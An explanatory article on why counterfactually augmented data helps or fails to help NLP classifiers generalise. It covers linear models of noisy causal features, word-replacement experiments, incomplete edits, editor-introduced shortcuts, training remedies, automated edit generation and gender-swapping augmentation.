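Human edits stop "horror" from predicting the label, but that does not explain why a classifier used the word when most reviews also contain better evidence, such as "terrible". *Explaining the Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data* suggests that a model gives weight to a spurious feature when the causal feature is measured with noise. Kaushik and colleagues derive this for a small linear model, then test whether the words that editors change behave like the causal feature in that model.

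### A causal feature measured with noise

The model has a hidden confounder z, a causal feature x₁, a spurious feature x₂ and an outcome y:

z := noise  
x₁ := z + noise  
x₂ := z + noise  
y := x₁ + noise

In a film review, x₁ could be the opinions expressed and x₂ the genre. Kaushik and colleagues allow any coefficients and variances, but here every coefficient is 1 and the noise terms are independent Gaussians with variance 1.

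A least-squares regression of y on the two features gives them the weights

w₁ = (V₂C₁ − C₁₂C₂) / (V₁V₂ − C₁₂²)  
w₂ = (V₁C₂ − C₁₂C₁) / (V₁V₂ − C₁₂²)

where V₁ and V₂ are the variances of the features, C₁₂ is the covariance between them, and C₁ and C₂ are their covariances with y. In this example V₁ = V₂ = 2, C₁₂ = 1, C₁ = 2 and C₂ = 1, so w₁ = 3/3 = 1 and w₂ = 0/3 = 0. Although x₂ is correlated with y, it adds nothing once the regression knows x₁.

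Suppose the regression uses a measurement of x₁ with independent noise of variance 1 instead of x₁ itself. This raises V₁ to 3 and leaves the covariances unchanged, so w₁ falls to 0.6 and w₂ rises to 0.2. The spurious feature gets weight because it provides information about z, and therefore about the true value of x₁. A high measurement of x₁ is more likely to reflect a high true value if x₂ is also high. As the noise variance goes to infinity, w₁ approaches 0 and w₂ approaches 0.5, the weight x₂ would get if it were the only feature.

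Noise on x₂ has the opposite effect. If x₂ also gets noise of variance 2, the weights become 7/11 = 0.64 and 1/11 = 0.09. This happens only because x₁ is noisy. If x₁ were measured exactly, the weights would stay at 1 and 0 however noisy x₂ was.

Statisticians call the shrinking of w₁ attenuation bias. Khani and Liang (2019), in *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups*, show that it can lead a model to treat people differently by group, even with unlimited data. Suppose students' knowledge fully determines the outcome, but a model sees only an exam score, which measures knowledge with noise of variance 1. Knowledge has variance 1 within each of two groups, and the group averages are 0 and 2. The best prediction is then halfway between the score and the group's average, so two students with the same score but from different groups get predictions one point apart. When Khani and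 Liang added noise to real data on school grades and crime rates, where the groups differed, the gap in error between groups widened. In data on law students, where the groups had similar averages and variances, the noise did not change the gap.

### When the label causes the feature

In the anticausal version, a reviewer's opinion y shapes the wording x₁, while another hidden attribute q, such as the kind of film, shapes x₂:

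y := z + noise  
q := z + noise  
x₁ := y + noise  
x₂ := q + noise

With all coefficients and variances again equal to 1, the regression gives x₂ a weight of 1/8 even if both features are measured exactly. Two people with the same opinion write different reviews, so the wording x₁ reflects the opinion imperfectly and x₂ still carries some information about y. In the formulas, this natural variation in x₁ adds to any measurement noise on x₁. The weight on x₂ would be zero only if the wording revealed the opinion perfectly.

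| Noise variance on x₁ | Noise variance on x₂ | Causal: weight on x₁ | Causal: weight on x₂ | Anticausal: weight on x₁ | Anticausal: weight on x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.63 | 0.13 |
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.64 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.64 | 0.09 | 0.47 | 0.11 |

### What an edit does to the weights

If an experimenter sets x₁ at random in the causal version, x₁ no longer depends on z, so x₂ is unrelated to both x₁ and y. C₁₂ and C₂ are then zero, and so is w₂, even if the regression still uses a noisy measurement of x₁. If the noise has variance 1 and x₁ keeps its original variance, w₁ is 0.67. The noise still shrinks w₁, but x₂ no longer carries the information about x₁ that the noise obscures.

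Kaushik and colleagues compare human editing to this intervention. The editor supplies a second value of x₁ that makes the opposite label correct, rather than choosing x₁ at random. In the linear model, the simplest such edit changes x₁ to −x₁ and keeps x₂. When the originals and edited copies are combined, the covariances of x₂ with x₁ and y cancel, so the weights on x₁ and x₂ are again 0.67 and 0. Training on the edited copies alone would give x₂ a weight of −0.2, which is consistent with classifiers trained only on edited reviews performing poorly on the originals.

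In the anticausal version, the edit simulates an intervention on the label. This also breaks the dependence between the label and z and reduces the weight on x₂ to zero.

### From measurement noise to text

Kaushik and colleagues argue that a network trained on a limited number of examples forms an imperfect internal representation of the causal features, and that this has an effect like measurement noise, even though the words of a review are observed without error. They offer this as an analogy and do not prove it.

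Ridge regression, a common technique, adds a penalty on the sum of the squared weights to the average squared error. Khani and Liang point to earlier work connecting such penalties with feature noise. A penalty with coefficient 1 changes the weights in exactly the same way as noise of variance 1 on every feature. In the causal example, this penalty gives weights of 0.63 and 0.13, even though x₁ is measured without noise. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) extends the connection to a simple type of over-parameterised network, showing that such a network is equivalent to a linear regression with a penalty that depends on the network's size.

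A shortage of examples can have a similar effect without noise or an explicit penalty. *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (2020) studies regressions that fit the training data perfectly with the smallest possible weights. If a spurious feature happens to equal the causal one in every training example, a weight of 1 on each feature fits as well as a weight of 2 on the causal feature alone. The regression uses both features because the squared weights then sum to 2 instead of 4.

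*Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias* (Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2023) proves a limit on how much the causal feature contributes to the output of a two-layer neural network early in training, with labels of 1 and −1. The limit depends on the noise-to-signal ratios of the spurious and causal features, R_s and R_c, where each ratio is the spread of the feature's noise divided by the feature's strength. At a certain point early in training, the causal feature contributes at most about √2 × R_s/R_c to the output for most examples. If R_s is a tenth of R_c, the limit is about 0.14. The theorem assumes that few examples break the spurious pattern, and it does not describe the network at the end of training.

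*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) notes that networks can also rely on one feature when a more predictive one is available. The noise account is consistent with this if the network represents the more predictive feature less accurately, but that inaccuracy is hard to measure directly.

### Replacing words at random

If the words that editors change correspond to x₁, corrupting them in the training data should push a model towards spurious features, and corrupting the other words should push it away from them. Kaushik and colleagues tested this prediction. The causal example shows the expected pattern. The regression uses x₁ with noise of variance 1 throughout, and the errors are measured on data without the extra noise and exclude the noise in y. In the last column, x₂ is set independently of z.

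| Extra noise in training | Weight on x₁ | Weight on x₂ | Error on data like the training data | Error when x₂ is independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| Variance 2 on x₁ | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.78 | 1.22 |
| Variance 2 on x₂ | 0.64 | 0.09 | 0.62 | 0.69 |

Noise on the causal feature x₁ raises the error on both familiar and changed data, with a larger increase on changed data. Noise on the spurious feature x₂ slightly raises the error on familiar data and lowers it on changed data.

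For sentiment, the researchers used the 1,707 original film reviews and treated the words that editors had changed as rationales, meaning words that justify the label. They replaced between 10% and 100% of either the rationales or the remaining words with random vocabulary words, trained classifiers on the corrupted reviews, and averaged the results of five runs. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after replacing all the rationales or all the remaining words. The SVM is a linear classifier, and the LSTM is a neural network that reads text word by word and was not pretrained.

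| Test data | SVM: rationales | SVM: other words | LSTM: rationales | LSTM: other words | BERT: rationales | BERT: other words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | −11.1 | −9.8 | −17.7 | −9.8 | −18.4 | −16.1 |
| Amazon | −26.7 | +3.7 | −21.2 | +3.0 | −20.1 | −14.4 |
| Twitter | −12.4 | +3.9 | −9.3 | −1.3 | −23.8 | −17.7 |
| Yelp | −28.4 | +1.5 | −24.8 | +4.2 | −31.4 | −13.6 |

The paper's text gives the SVM's loss on Yelp as 28.7 points, but the accuracies in its table, 79.9% and 51.5%, differ by 28.4.

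The SVM results fit the prediction well. On film reviews, both kinds of noise reduced its performance by about the same amount, so the rationales and the other words were about equally useful there. On the other sources, losing the rationales reduced performance sharply, while losing the other words improved it a little. If the rationales simply carried more information about the label, losing them should have hurt performance much more than losing the other words on film reviews too.

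The SVM's accuracy on edited film reviews is consistent with this. After training with noised rationales, it classified 76.7% of the original test reviews correctly but only 17.1% of the edited ones. A classifier that used only the words the editors left unchanged would score about 23% on the edited reviews.

BERT fits this explanation less well, because replacing the other words lowered its accuracy everywhere. Replacing only 30% of them did raise its accuracy, from 76.2% to 79.2% on Amazon and from 83.7% to 85.1% on Yelp. But its accuracy also rose, to 82.4% and 88.3%, when the researchers replaced 10% of the words that an automatic method had picked out as important. A little noise may therefore help BERT for reasons unrelated to causal features.

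The losses at high noise levels probably occurred partly because the model trained on scrambled reviews and then had to classify fluent ones. *What to Learn, and How* (2021) makes a similar point about masking, which gives a model inputs unlike those it has trained on. The SVM ignores word order, so scrambling removed less information it could use than it did for BERT. Most words in a film review are not rationales, so replacing all the non-rationales destroys far more of the text than replacing all the rationales. That makes it more striking that replacing the non-rationales usually did less harm outside film reviews.

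Among pretrained models, the result that most clearly fits this explanation comes from a separate set of film reviews in which annotators had highlighted the evidence for each label. When 60% of the words outside the highlights were replaced with random ones, the accuracy of Longformer, a model similar to BERT that can read longer texts, fell from 97.5% to 86.4% on film reviews. Its accuracy rose from 81.8% to 84.1% on Amazon, from 80.3% to 85.3% on Twitter, and from 88.6% to 89.9% on Yelp. The gains disappeared when all of the words outside the highlights were replaced. Accuracy on Yelp was then 84.7%, which is 3.9 points lower than with no words replaced, although the paper's text describes the change as a gain.

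Kaushik and colleagues call their analysis speculative and acknowledge that real text is messier than their linear model. They also point out that a spurious feature may still be predictive in a new domain. A link between genre and opinion learned from book reviews would be useless for reviews of kitchen appliances but might hold for audiobooks, where a model that stopped using genre would lose accuracy.

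### The same test on sentence pairs

Many NLI pairs have only one or two words marked as rationales. The first experiment therefore used only pairs with at least ten. This left no neutral pairs, so BERT was trained to distinguish entailment from contradiction, a task on which guessing gives 50% accuracy. In these pairs the rationale words often outnumber the other words, so replacing all the rationale words changes more of the text than replacing all the others. A second experiment used only pairs in which the numbers of rationale and non-rationale words were within 30% of each other.

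The table gives BERT's accuracy in per cent. "Matched" and "mismatched" are the two parts of the MNLI validation set.

| Test data | Selected pairs: no noise | Rationales noised | Others noised | Similar counts: no noise | Rationales noised | Others noised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same source | 91.6 | 71.9 | 85.4 | 90.0 | 69.7 | 74.9 |
| Edited premises | 72.7 | 51.4 | 70.4 | 66.9 | 51.5 | 62.5 |
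| Edited hypotheses | 84.7 | 53.2 | 79.2 | 79.2 | 61.8 | 70.8 |
| MNLI, matched | 75.6 | 53.3 | 70.8 | 74.1 | 54.6 | 61.9 |
| MNLI, mismatched | 77.9 | 52.5 | 72.8 | 76.1 | 54.4 | 61.1 |

Replacing the other words always did less harm than replacing the rationales, but it never raised accuracy at full noise. Much of the difference came from the unequal counts. On MNLI, the gap between the two kinds of noise was 18 to 20 points for the selected pairs and about 7 for pairs with similar counts.

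The NLI results are weaker evidence for the causal account than the SVM results, because the rationales mattered more than other words on the training source as well, as one would expect if people had simply marked the most informative words. Across both tasks, the experiments support the claim that noise on rationales does more harm in new domains than noise on other words. They support the stronger claim, that noise on the other words improves accuracy in new domains, only for some sentiment classifiers and noise levels.

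### Can a program find the causal words?

Kaushik and colleagues repeated the sentiment test with words chosen automatically, using attention or saliency. Attention is the weight some networks give each word, and saliency measures how strongly a small change to a word's representation would change the output. The table gives the change in accuracy on Yelp, in percentage points, after replacing all the chosen words or all the others.

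| Who or what chose the words | SVM: chosen words | SVM: other words | BERT: chosen words | BERT: other words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human editors | −28.4 | +1.5 | −31.4 | −13.6 |
| Attention | −4.0 | −5.5 | −14.8 | −26.2 |
| Saliency | −7.7 | −1.3 | −1.0 | −30.6 |

Words chosen by attention and saliency did not show the same pattern as words chosen by humans. For BERT, replacing the chosen words did less harm than replacing the rest. This suggests that the editors identified something that attention and saliency missed, but the comparison does not control for how many words each method chose. The attention weights also came from an LSTM, not from the classifiers under test. The results for the highlighted reviews are harder to interpret because the printed SVM figures for noise on the chosen words are identical for attention and saliency, which looks like a copying error.

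Later work weakens the conclusion that only people can find such words. In *AutoCAD*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2022) chose words by their saliency in a larger pretrained model, RoBERTa, using only examples that RoBERTa classified correctly. The chosen words overlapped moderately with human highlights on NLI pairs (F1 = 0.46). Masking them in BERT's training data reduced accuracy much more than masking the other words did on every test set.

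Wen and colleagues also had a language model rewrite the chosen words to fit another label. Adding these edits raised BERT's average accuracy on six harder NLI test sets from 60.4% to 68.4%, compared with 65.4% for human edits. However, the language model edited all 20,000 training pairs, while people had edited only a small part of them.

A large fall in accuracy does not prove that words are causal. *SALAD* treats a part of speech as causal if the reduction in accuracy exceeds a threshold, but a part of speech that the model used as a shortcut could also exceed it on data from the training source. Kaushik and colleagues' test is informative because it includes a comparison with new domains.

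### Training on the marked words

If rationales are like causal features, a model that sees only rationales should do better in new domains. *Practical Benefits of Feature Feedback Under Distribution Shift* (Katakkar, Yoo and colleagues, 2021) tests a method close to this. One model learns from human highlights to extract rationales, and a second predicts the label from the extracted words alone. With ELECTRA, another pretrained language model, accuracy on film reviews hardly changed, from 93.2% to 93.1%. It rose from 72.8% to 84.2% on Amazon and from 79.0% to 94.7% on Yelp, with no significant change on Twitter.

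The method failed on NLI, where ELECTRA's F1 score fell from 96.0 to 85.4 on the training source and from 86.5 to 77.1 on the matched part of MNLI. Katakkar and colleagues suggest this is because annotators had marked 80% of the distinct words in the NLI data as a rationale at least once, compared with 21% in the film reviews. "Amazing" is evidence of a good review almost anywhere, but hardly any word is evidence of entailment by itself. The relation between two sentences determines the label in NLI, so dividing the words into causal and spurious ones probably describes that task poorly.

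Images allow a similar test, because the object and its surroundings occupy different parts of the picture. Singla, Moayeri and Feizi (2022), in *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet*, built a set of over a million photographs with masks marking the object. They added noise outside the masks during training. Accuracy on test images with noise in the same regions rose from 52.0% to 59.2%, though the results varied by several points between runs. Accuracy on unaltered images fell from 74.4% to 73.7%. When every training batch contained noise, the networks overfitted to it and lost more accuracy on unaltered images, so the researchers left a random share of the batches without noise.

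The gain probably came from the networks depending less on the surroundings. A general tolerance for noise would likely also have raised accuracy with noise on the object itself, which did not rise (12.1% before and 11.5% after). All the photographs come from ImageNet, so the experiment does not show how the networks would perform on pictures from another source.

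## What goes wrong when edits change only some causal features

In Kaushik and colleagues' linear model, the editor has only one causal feature to change, but real texts usually have several. Suppose a premise describes two children eating a pizza, and the hypothesis is that two children are eating something. An editor can turn this entailment into a contradiction by changing "eating" to "drinking" or "two" to "three". If every editor changes the verb, the number stays the same while the label flips, so the number stops predicting the label, just as "horror" did. Joshi and He (2021) use a similar example in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* to argue that edits can stop a model from learning causal features that the editors leave alone.

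### A model with edited and unedited causal features

Their model is anticausal. The label y is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and it shifts the average of every feature:

x_e := y μ_e + noise (causal, edited)  
x_u := y μ_u + noise (causal, unedited)  
x_s := y μ_s + noise (spurious)

Each feature can consist of several numbers, and all the noise is independent with variance 1. The strength of a feature's signal is the squared length of its μ. The causal features have a total strength of 1, with m from the edited ones and 1 − m from the unedited ones. The spurious features also have a strength of 1 in training, but their equation may change at test time.

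An edit flips the label and adds −2yμ_e to the edited causal features, x_e, giving them the values they would have had under the opposite label. The spurious features, x_s, keep their values and so get no weight, as in Kaushik and colleagues' model. This yields the ideal predictor if the edits cover every causal feature. Otherwise, the unedited causal features, x_u, also keep their values when the label flips, so nothing in the data distinguishes them from x_s, and they get zero weight too.

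| Training | Weights on x_e, x_u, x_s |
|---|---|
| Ideal predictor (complete edits) | μ_e/2, μ_u/2, 0 |
| Originals only | μ_e/3, μ_u/3, μ_s/3 |
| Incomplete edits | μ_e/(1 + m), 0, 0 |

Joshi and He measure a predictor's error as the mean squared difference between its output and the ideal predictor's, on test data in which x_s is pure noise. For training on the originals this is 1/6. For incomplete edits it is

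1/2 + m/(1 + m) − 2m/(1 + m) = (1 − m) / (2(1 + m))

The first two terms are the mean squares of the two outputs, and the third is twice the mean of their product. The error exceeds 1/6 when m is below 1/2, so edits that cover less than half of the causal signal do harm.

Joshi and He's Proposition 1 puts this threshold at 0.767. The difference arises because their appendix mistakenly sets the covariance between the edited and unedited causal features to zero. The label shifts both, so they are correlated. Omitting their covariance reduces the last term to m, which is too small and makes the calculated error too large. With m = 0.6, for example, the printed formula gives an error of 0.275, which would make the edits harmful, but the correct error is 0.125, lower than without edits.

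| Share of causal signal edited (m) | Error | Error by the printed formula | Accuracy at test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.300 | 0.450 | 69% |
| 0.5 | 0.167 | 0.333 | 76% |
| 0.6 | 0.125 | 0.275 | 78% |
| 0.75 | 0.071 | 0.179 | 81% |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 84% |
| No edits | 0.167 | 0.167 | 76% |

Incomplete edits can still be worse than none, but the share of the causal signal they must cover to break even depends on the strength of the spurious features. If those features are s times as strong as the causal ones, instead of equally strong, the same calculation gives a threshold of 1/(1 + s). Edits must cover a fifth of the causal signal when the spurious features are four times as strong, and four fifths when they are a quarter as strong.

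Fan, Chen and colleagues (2023) analyse nearly the same model in *Unlock the Potential of Counterfactually-Augmented Data in Out-Of-Distribution Generalization*, using a different method, Fisher's linear discriminant. They compare the direction of each classifier's weights with the ideal classifier's. With noise of variance 1, their formulas also give a threshold of 1/(1 + s), which supports the correction.

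Both analyses assume that the spurious features are useless at test time, but their correlation with the label can also reverse. If x_s predicted the wrong label as strongly as it had predicted the right one in training, the classifier trained without edits would fall to 50% accuracy. Classifiers trained with incomplete edits would keep the accuracies in the table, so even narrow edits would help in this case.

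### Results by type of edit

To see whether real edits have this effect, Joshi and He sorted Kaushik and colleagues' NLI edits into six types. "Lexical" edits replace a few words with others of the same part of speech, such as "swimming" with "running", and "resemantic" edits replace a short phrase. The others are insertions, deletions, negations and changes to a number or quantity. Only lexical edits, insertions and resemantic edits were common enough to train on. For each of these, Joshi and He trained RoBERTa on 700 originals and their 700 edits, and compared it with RoBERTa trained on 1,400 ordinary SNLI pairs. The table gives average accuracy in per cent over five runs.

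| Training data | Lexical | Insertion | Resemantic | Quantity | Negation | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 75.2 | 74.9 | 76.8 | 74.4 | 69.3 | 65.8 |
| Lexical edits | 79.7 | 68.6 | 71.5 | 69.9 | 66.0 | 61.8 |
| Insertions | 67.8 | 79.3 | 70.5 | 66.3 | 55.0 | 69.8 |
| Resemantic edits | 77.1 | 76.4 | 75.3 | 71.3 | 66.8 | 70.2 |

Training on lexical edits or insertions raised accuracy on edits of the same type and lowered it on most others. Training on insertions lowered accuracy on negation by 14 points, although that test set has only 80 examples. Training on resemantic edits worked better on unseen types, probably because replacing a phrase can change almost anything in a sentence.

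These runs had different random starting points but used the same sample of training data. Joshi and He's appendix repeats the experiment with five different samples, and only insertions still did harm. Models trained on lexical or resemantic edits beat the ordinary models on all six types, while training on insertions lowered accuracy on four of the five unseen types, including from 66.8% to 57.8% on negation. The evidence that edits of one type damage performance on others therefore comes mainly from insertions.

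The harm also mostly disappeared in a larger training set of 7,000 examples, a tenth of them edits. The model trained with insertions and the ordinary model both scored 77.3% on negation. In the other nine tenths of the data, the causal features that the edits left unchanged still predicted the label, so using them still helped the model fit the training data.

Results were similar on BoolQ, a collection of yes-or-no questions. Joshi and He replaced 683 of its 9,427 training questions with edits of one type. Negation edits raised accuracy on negation from 62.6% to 72.9% but lowered it by 2 to 3 points on lexical and resemantic edits. Lexical edits raised accuracy on all five types tested, by 2 to 12 points.

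All of these test sets contain edited examples, so a model can score well by learning the editors' habits. MNLI contains none. For a test on MNLI, Joshi and He kept the training set at 1,400 examples and increased the variety of the edits, starting with insertions and adding one type at a time. Accuracy rose as they added types, and with all types it exceeded the accuracy from training on ordinary SNLI data. The gain may not come from variety alone, because insertions did worst in the other experiment and each added type reduced their share of the training set.

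More edits do not necessarily bring more variety. On MNLI, CAD beat the same amount of ordinary data only below about 2,000 examples. Beyond that, ordinary data kept improving the model while CAD levelled off. For yes-or-no questions, the two were about equal at 1,000 examples, and further edits lowered the score on data from another source. Joshi and He's explanation is that every new ordinary example may involve a new causal feature, while a new edit often repeats a familiar kind of change. This would also explain why Huang and colleagues saw no benefit from the full set of 8,300 pairs.

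The type of model mattered as well:

| Training data | BERT, MNLI accuracy | RoBERTa, MNLI accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SNLI pairs | 59.7% | 73.8% |
| CAD | 60.2% | 70.0% |

BERT's gain of half a point is within the variation between runs, but RoBERTa's loss of 3.8 points exceeds it. RoBERTa was pretrained on more text than BERT, and Joshi and He suggest that it can already pick up causal features that appear only rarely in ordinary data. Edits that direct it to only a few of those features would then hurt its performance more than they help.

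### Shortcuts that editors add

Editors can also create new spurious correlations if many of them make the same change to reach the same label. The easiest way to contradict a statement is to put "not" in it, so editors add the word mainly when they need a contradiction. In ordinary SNLI data, hypotheses with a negation word are already mostly contradictions, and Joshi and He found that the share is even higher in CAD.

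Two tests confirmed that models learn this shortcut. The first appends "and false is not true" to MNLI hypotheses, which adds a negation without changing the correct label. Accuracy was 57.5% after training on ordinary pairs but 49.6% after training on CAD. The second uses MNLI pairs that naturally contain a negation word but are not contradictions, and accuracy on these fell from 63.3% to 55.7%. *PairCFR* also found that training on the edits lowered accuracy on a negation test, from 52.5% to 45.8% for RoBERTa and from 41.0% to 35.4% for BERT.

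A second shortcut is to predict entailment when nearly all the words of the hypothesis also appear in the premise. Such pairs are usually labeled entailment in SNLI, and minimal edits increase this tendency too. But the evidence that this makes models worse is weak. Joshi and He tested models on HANS, which was built to expose the shortcut. On its non-entailed pairs, the models scored below 10% with or without edits, so accuracy could hardly fall further. In *PairCFR*, accuracy on a word-overlap stress test rose with the edits, from 61.8% to 64.8% for RoBERTa and from 50.8% to 54.7% for BERT.

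In sexism detection, edits that removed gendered words had a similar side effect, because they made those words a stronger sign of sexism. Sen and colleagues compared models trained on different kinds of edits to hateful and sexist posts. On HateCheck, models trained only on edits to words such as "women" or the names of minorities gave the most false alarms. For hate speech, training on an equal mix of these edits and more general ones, such as adding a negation, reduced the false alarms without lowering the F1 score.

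### Changing the training method

Fan and colleagues keep the existing edits and change how the model learns from them. They use the term "myopia" when a model fails to use causal features that the edits left unchanged. Editors usually change words rather than sentence structure, so a model trained on counterfactually augmented data (CAD) may not learn to use structure. In one example, a reviewer called a film predictable but stylish. A model trained on the original reviews classified the sentence as positive with 99% confidence, while one trained on CAD classified it as negative with 52% confidence.

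The proposed remedy is to average a classifier trained on the originals with one trained on CAD. The first uses all the causal features but also the spurious ones, while the second drops the spurious features along with the unedited causal ones. Their average can be more accurate than either alone. In the linear model with m = 1/2 and s = 1, each classifier alone is 76% accurate at test. The best average, which gives the classifier trained on the originals a third of the weight, is 79% accurate.

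In place of this average, they add two penalties to the training error:

- The first treats originals and edits as two environments, in the manner of Arjovsky and colleagues' invariant risk minimisation. It is large if rescaling the model's output would reduce the error in either environment.
- The second compares the model's internal representations of an original and its edit. It ignores the part of each that affects the predicted label and penalises any difference between the remaining parts.

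The first penalty has a theoretical weakness, because comparing originals with edits can't separate unedited causal features from spurious ones. In the linear model, both kinds of feature predict the label correctly in the originals and wrongly in the edited copies, so a method that keeps only what is stable across the two sets would discard both. Even the best average gives the two kinds the same relative weight. Separating them requires other information, such as what the model learned in pretraining.

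The penalties still improved every average that Fan and colleagues report. With human edits, RoBERTa's accuracy rose from 91.6% to 93.0% on three other sources of reviews and from 71.0% to 72.7% on MNLI. *PairCFR* reports a smaller gain for NLI from an independent test of the method. It also proposes another remedy, a contrastive loss that pulls together the representations of examples with the same label and pushes apart those of examples with different labels. Most pairs of examples with different labels are not edits of each other, so they differ in many features, and training a model to separate them encourages it to use more than the edited words.

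The table gives RoBERTa's NLI accuracy in per cent. The average covers both parts of MNLI and three stress tests, including the negation test. The model in the second row was trained using a contrastive loss with copies machine-translated into another language and back, without any label-flipping edits.

| Training | Average | Negation test |
|---|---|---|
| Originals | 64.7 | 52.5 |
| Originals, contrastive loss | 65.9 | 56.9 |
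| CAD | 63.8 | 45.8 |
| CAD, Fan and colleagues' penalties | 64.7 | 51.7 |
| CAD, each original next to its edits | 66.0 | 54.4 |
| CAD, contrastive loss (*PairCFR*) | 66.8 | 55.2 |

Fan and colleagues' penalties only brought the model back to the level it reached with ordinary data. *PairCFR* did better, but a contrastive loss without edits provided more than half of its advantage over ordinary training. Another change was to put each original and its edits in the same batch, the small group of examples from which a model computes each update, instead of shuffling them. This more than reversed the drop that the edits had caused in RoBERTa's score on the negation test, but it lowered the average score of T5, a model that produces its answers as text, by about a point.

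### Making the edits more varied

A more direct remedy is to cover more causal features, and *PairCFR* gives some support for this. T5's average rose from 58.6% with one edit per original to 64.5% with four, which covered both alternative labels and changes to either sentence. The training set also grew from 3,300 to 8,300 examples, so variety was not the only difference. The four-edit model also beat one trained on 20,000 originals, which averaged 61.2%, but nearly all of that advantage came from the word-overlap test.

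Howard and colleagues allow edits that are less minimal. Their program, NeuroCounterfactuals, picks out the phrases in a film review that say what it is about, such as "plot devices". A language model trained only on reviews of the opposite sentiment then writes a new sentence that must contain those phrases. It can change the structure of the sentence as well as its adjectives. To compare sources of edits fairly, the researchers trained RoBERTa on 8,173 sentences each time, 2,203 of them edits:

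| Source of edits | Twitter | Yelp | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.9 | 94.7 | 90.4 |
| Automatic, swapping words for antonyms | 77.6 | 94.2 | 91.0 |
| NeuroCounterfactuals | 78.7 | 94.8 | 91.9 |
| Human, minimal | 80.3 | 94.5 | 91.9 |

The freer edits beat the automatic word swaps on all three sources, but the gain over no edits was at most 1.5 points, and human edits remained better on Twitter. Without the required phrases, the new sentences had little to do with the originals, and accuracy fell on nearly every test set. Among the freer edits, those closer to the original did slightly better on Twitter and Amazon. The best edits therefore seem to lie between minimal and unconstrained. In a sample of 50 of this version's edits, only about half reversed the sentiment.

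For NLI, the largest gains come from *DISCO* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2022). *DISCO* splits a premise into phrases, blanks out one at a time, and prompts GPT-3, a large language model from 2020, to fill the gap so that a different label becomes correct. To address the shortcuts directly, it then discards edits that rely on negation words or excessive word overlap. Finally, it uses a strong NLI model to keep only the edits that make the new label much more likely.

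The edits were far more varied than human ones. They scored 0.23 for overlap with one another, compared with 0.79 for the human edits, on a scale where 1 means identical wording. About 83% of each set had the intended label. The table shows the accuracy of a large RoBERTa model trained on each set. The last column gives accuracy on one of two MNLI subsets that exclude pairs a model can solve from the hypothesis alone.

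| Training data | Examples | Stress test | HANS | Hard MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of SNLI | 100,000 | 69.5 | 65.8 | 78.0 |
| The same and human edits | 108,330 | 71.3 | 65.5 | 79.0 |
| The same and *DISCO* | 165,418 | 77.0 | 70.1 | 80.5 |
| *DISCO* only | 75,000 | 76.3 | 70.7 | 79.2 |
| All of SNLI | 549,367 | 72.4 | 73.1 | 78.5 |

*DISCO* added many more examples than the human editors did, which partly explains its lead over them. But quantity cannot explain why training on 75,000 of its examples beat training on all of SNLI on the stress test and on hard MNLI. The examples may have been more varied, or they may have reflected some of what the strong model that filtered the edits had learned. Dixit, Paranjape and colleagues (2022), in *CORE*, also seek variety, by retrieving naturally written texts and giving them to a language model as material for its edits. They report better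 out-of-domain accuracy than other augmentation methods for both sentiment and NLI.

Newer language models still do not reliably make good edits. *iFlip* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026) prompted a 70-billion-parameter Llama model for minimal edits. A single request changed a BERT classifier's prediction for 92% of film reviews but only 53% of edited NLI hypotheses. Repeated feedback raised these figures to nearly 100% and 68%. In the multilingual study *Macro* (2026), one generator's poor edits lowered accuracy on two classification tasks by 0.8% and 2.2% compared with using no edits, while the paper's own, better edits raised it on both.

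Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, try to cover the causal features systematically. They work on reward models, which score a language model's answers during its training and often favour long or neatly formatted ones. A language model first lists what makes an answer good, such as factual accuracy and relevance. It then rewrites answers to improve or worsen one of these attributes at a time. To discourage reliance on spurious features, the researchers also match pairs of answers with an unrelated question and label each pair a tie, since neither answer addresses the question.

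On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, a model based on Gemma-2-9B scored 81.2% with ordinary training, 82.5% with an earlier augmentation method and 87.8% with this method. Training on the rewritten answers without the ties gave worse results than training on both. The researchers do not need to know the spurious features, but the language model has to list the causal ones, and any attribute it leaves out gets no edits of its own.

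## Gender swapping in training data for a single task

Gender swapping doesn't require a list of causal features, because it changes one known attribute and keeps the label. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing*, called the general method counterfactual data augmentation (CDA). Unlike CAD, in which editors flip the label, CDA takes every training example with input x and label y and adds the copy (c(x), y), where c swaps the attribute. If c changes only gender, and the correct label doesn't depend on gender, gender no longer predicts the label in the enlarged data.

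Lu and colleagues mainly tested CDA on coreference resolution, the task of finding which expressions in a text refer to the same person or thing. In "The doctor ran because he is late", a system should link "he" to "the doctor", and it should give the link the same score if the pronoun is "she". If most doctors in the training texts are men, the system can learn to score the link higher for "he".

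Gender is still partly relevant to this task, though. In "The king thanked his sister because she had helped", "she" must refer to the sister. The swap therefore has to change all the gendered words together. "The queen thanked her brother because he had helped" keeps the agreement between pronoun and noun, so a system can still learn to use it. Changing only the pronoun would have broken this agreement, which is a causal feature.

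### Word lists and the bias measure

The naive version of the swap uses a list of 124 word pairs, such as "he" and "she" or "actor" and "actress", and replaces each listed word with its partner. The grammar-aware version adds two rules. "Her" becomes "him" or "his" depending on its part of speech. A gendered word stays unchanged if it refers to the same person as a proper noun, so that "Queen Elizabeth" does not become "King Elizabeth".

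To measure bias, Lu and colleagues inserted occupations into 20 template sentences like the one about the doctor. They compared the score s that a system gives to the link between occupation and pronoun when the pronoun is "he" and when it is "she":

bias = average over occupations of | average over templates of (s with "he" − s with "she") |

The absolute value prevents a preference for male engineers from cancelling a preference for female nurses.

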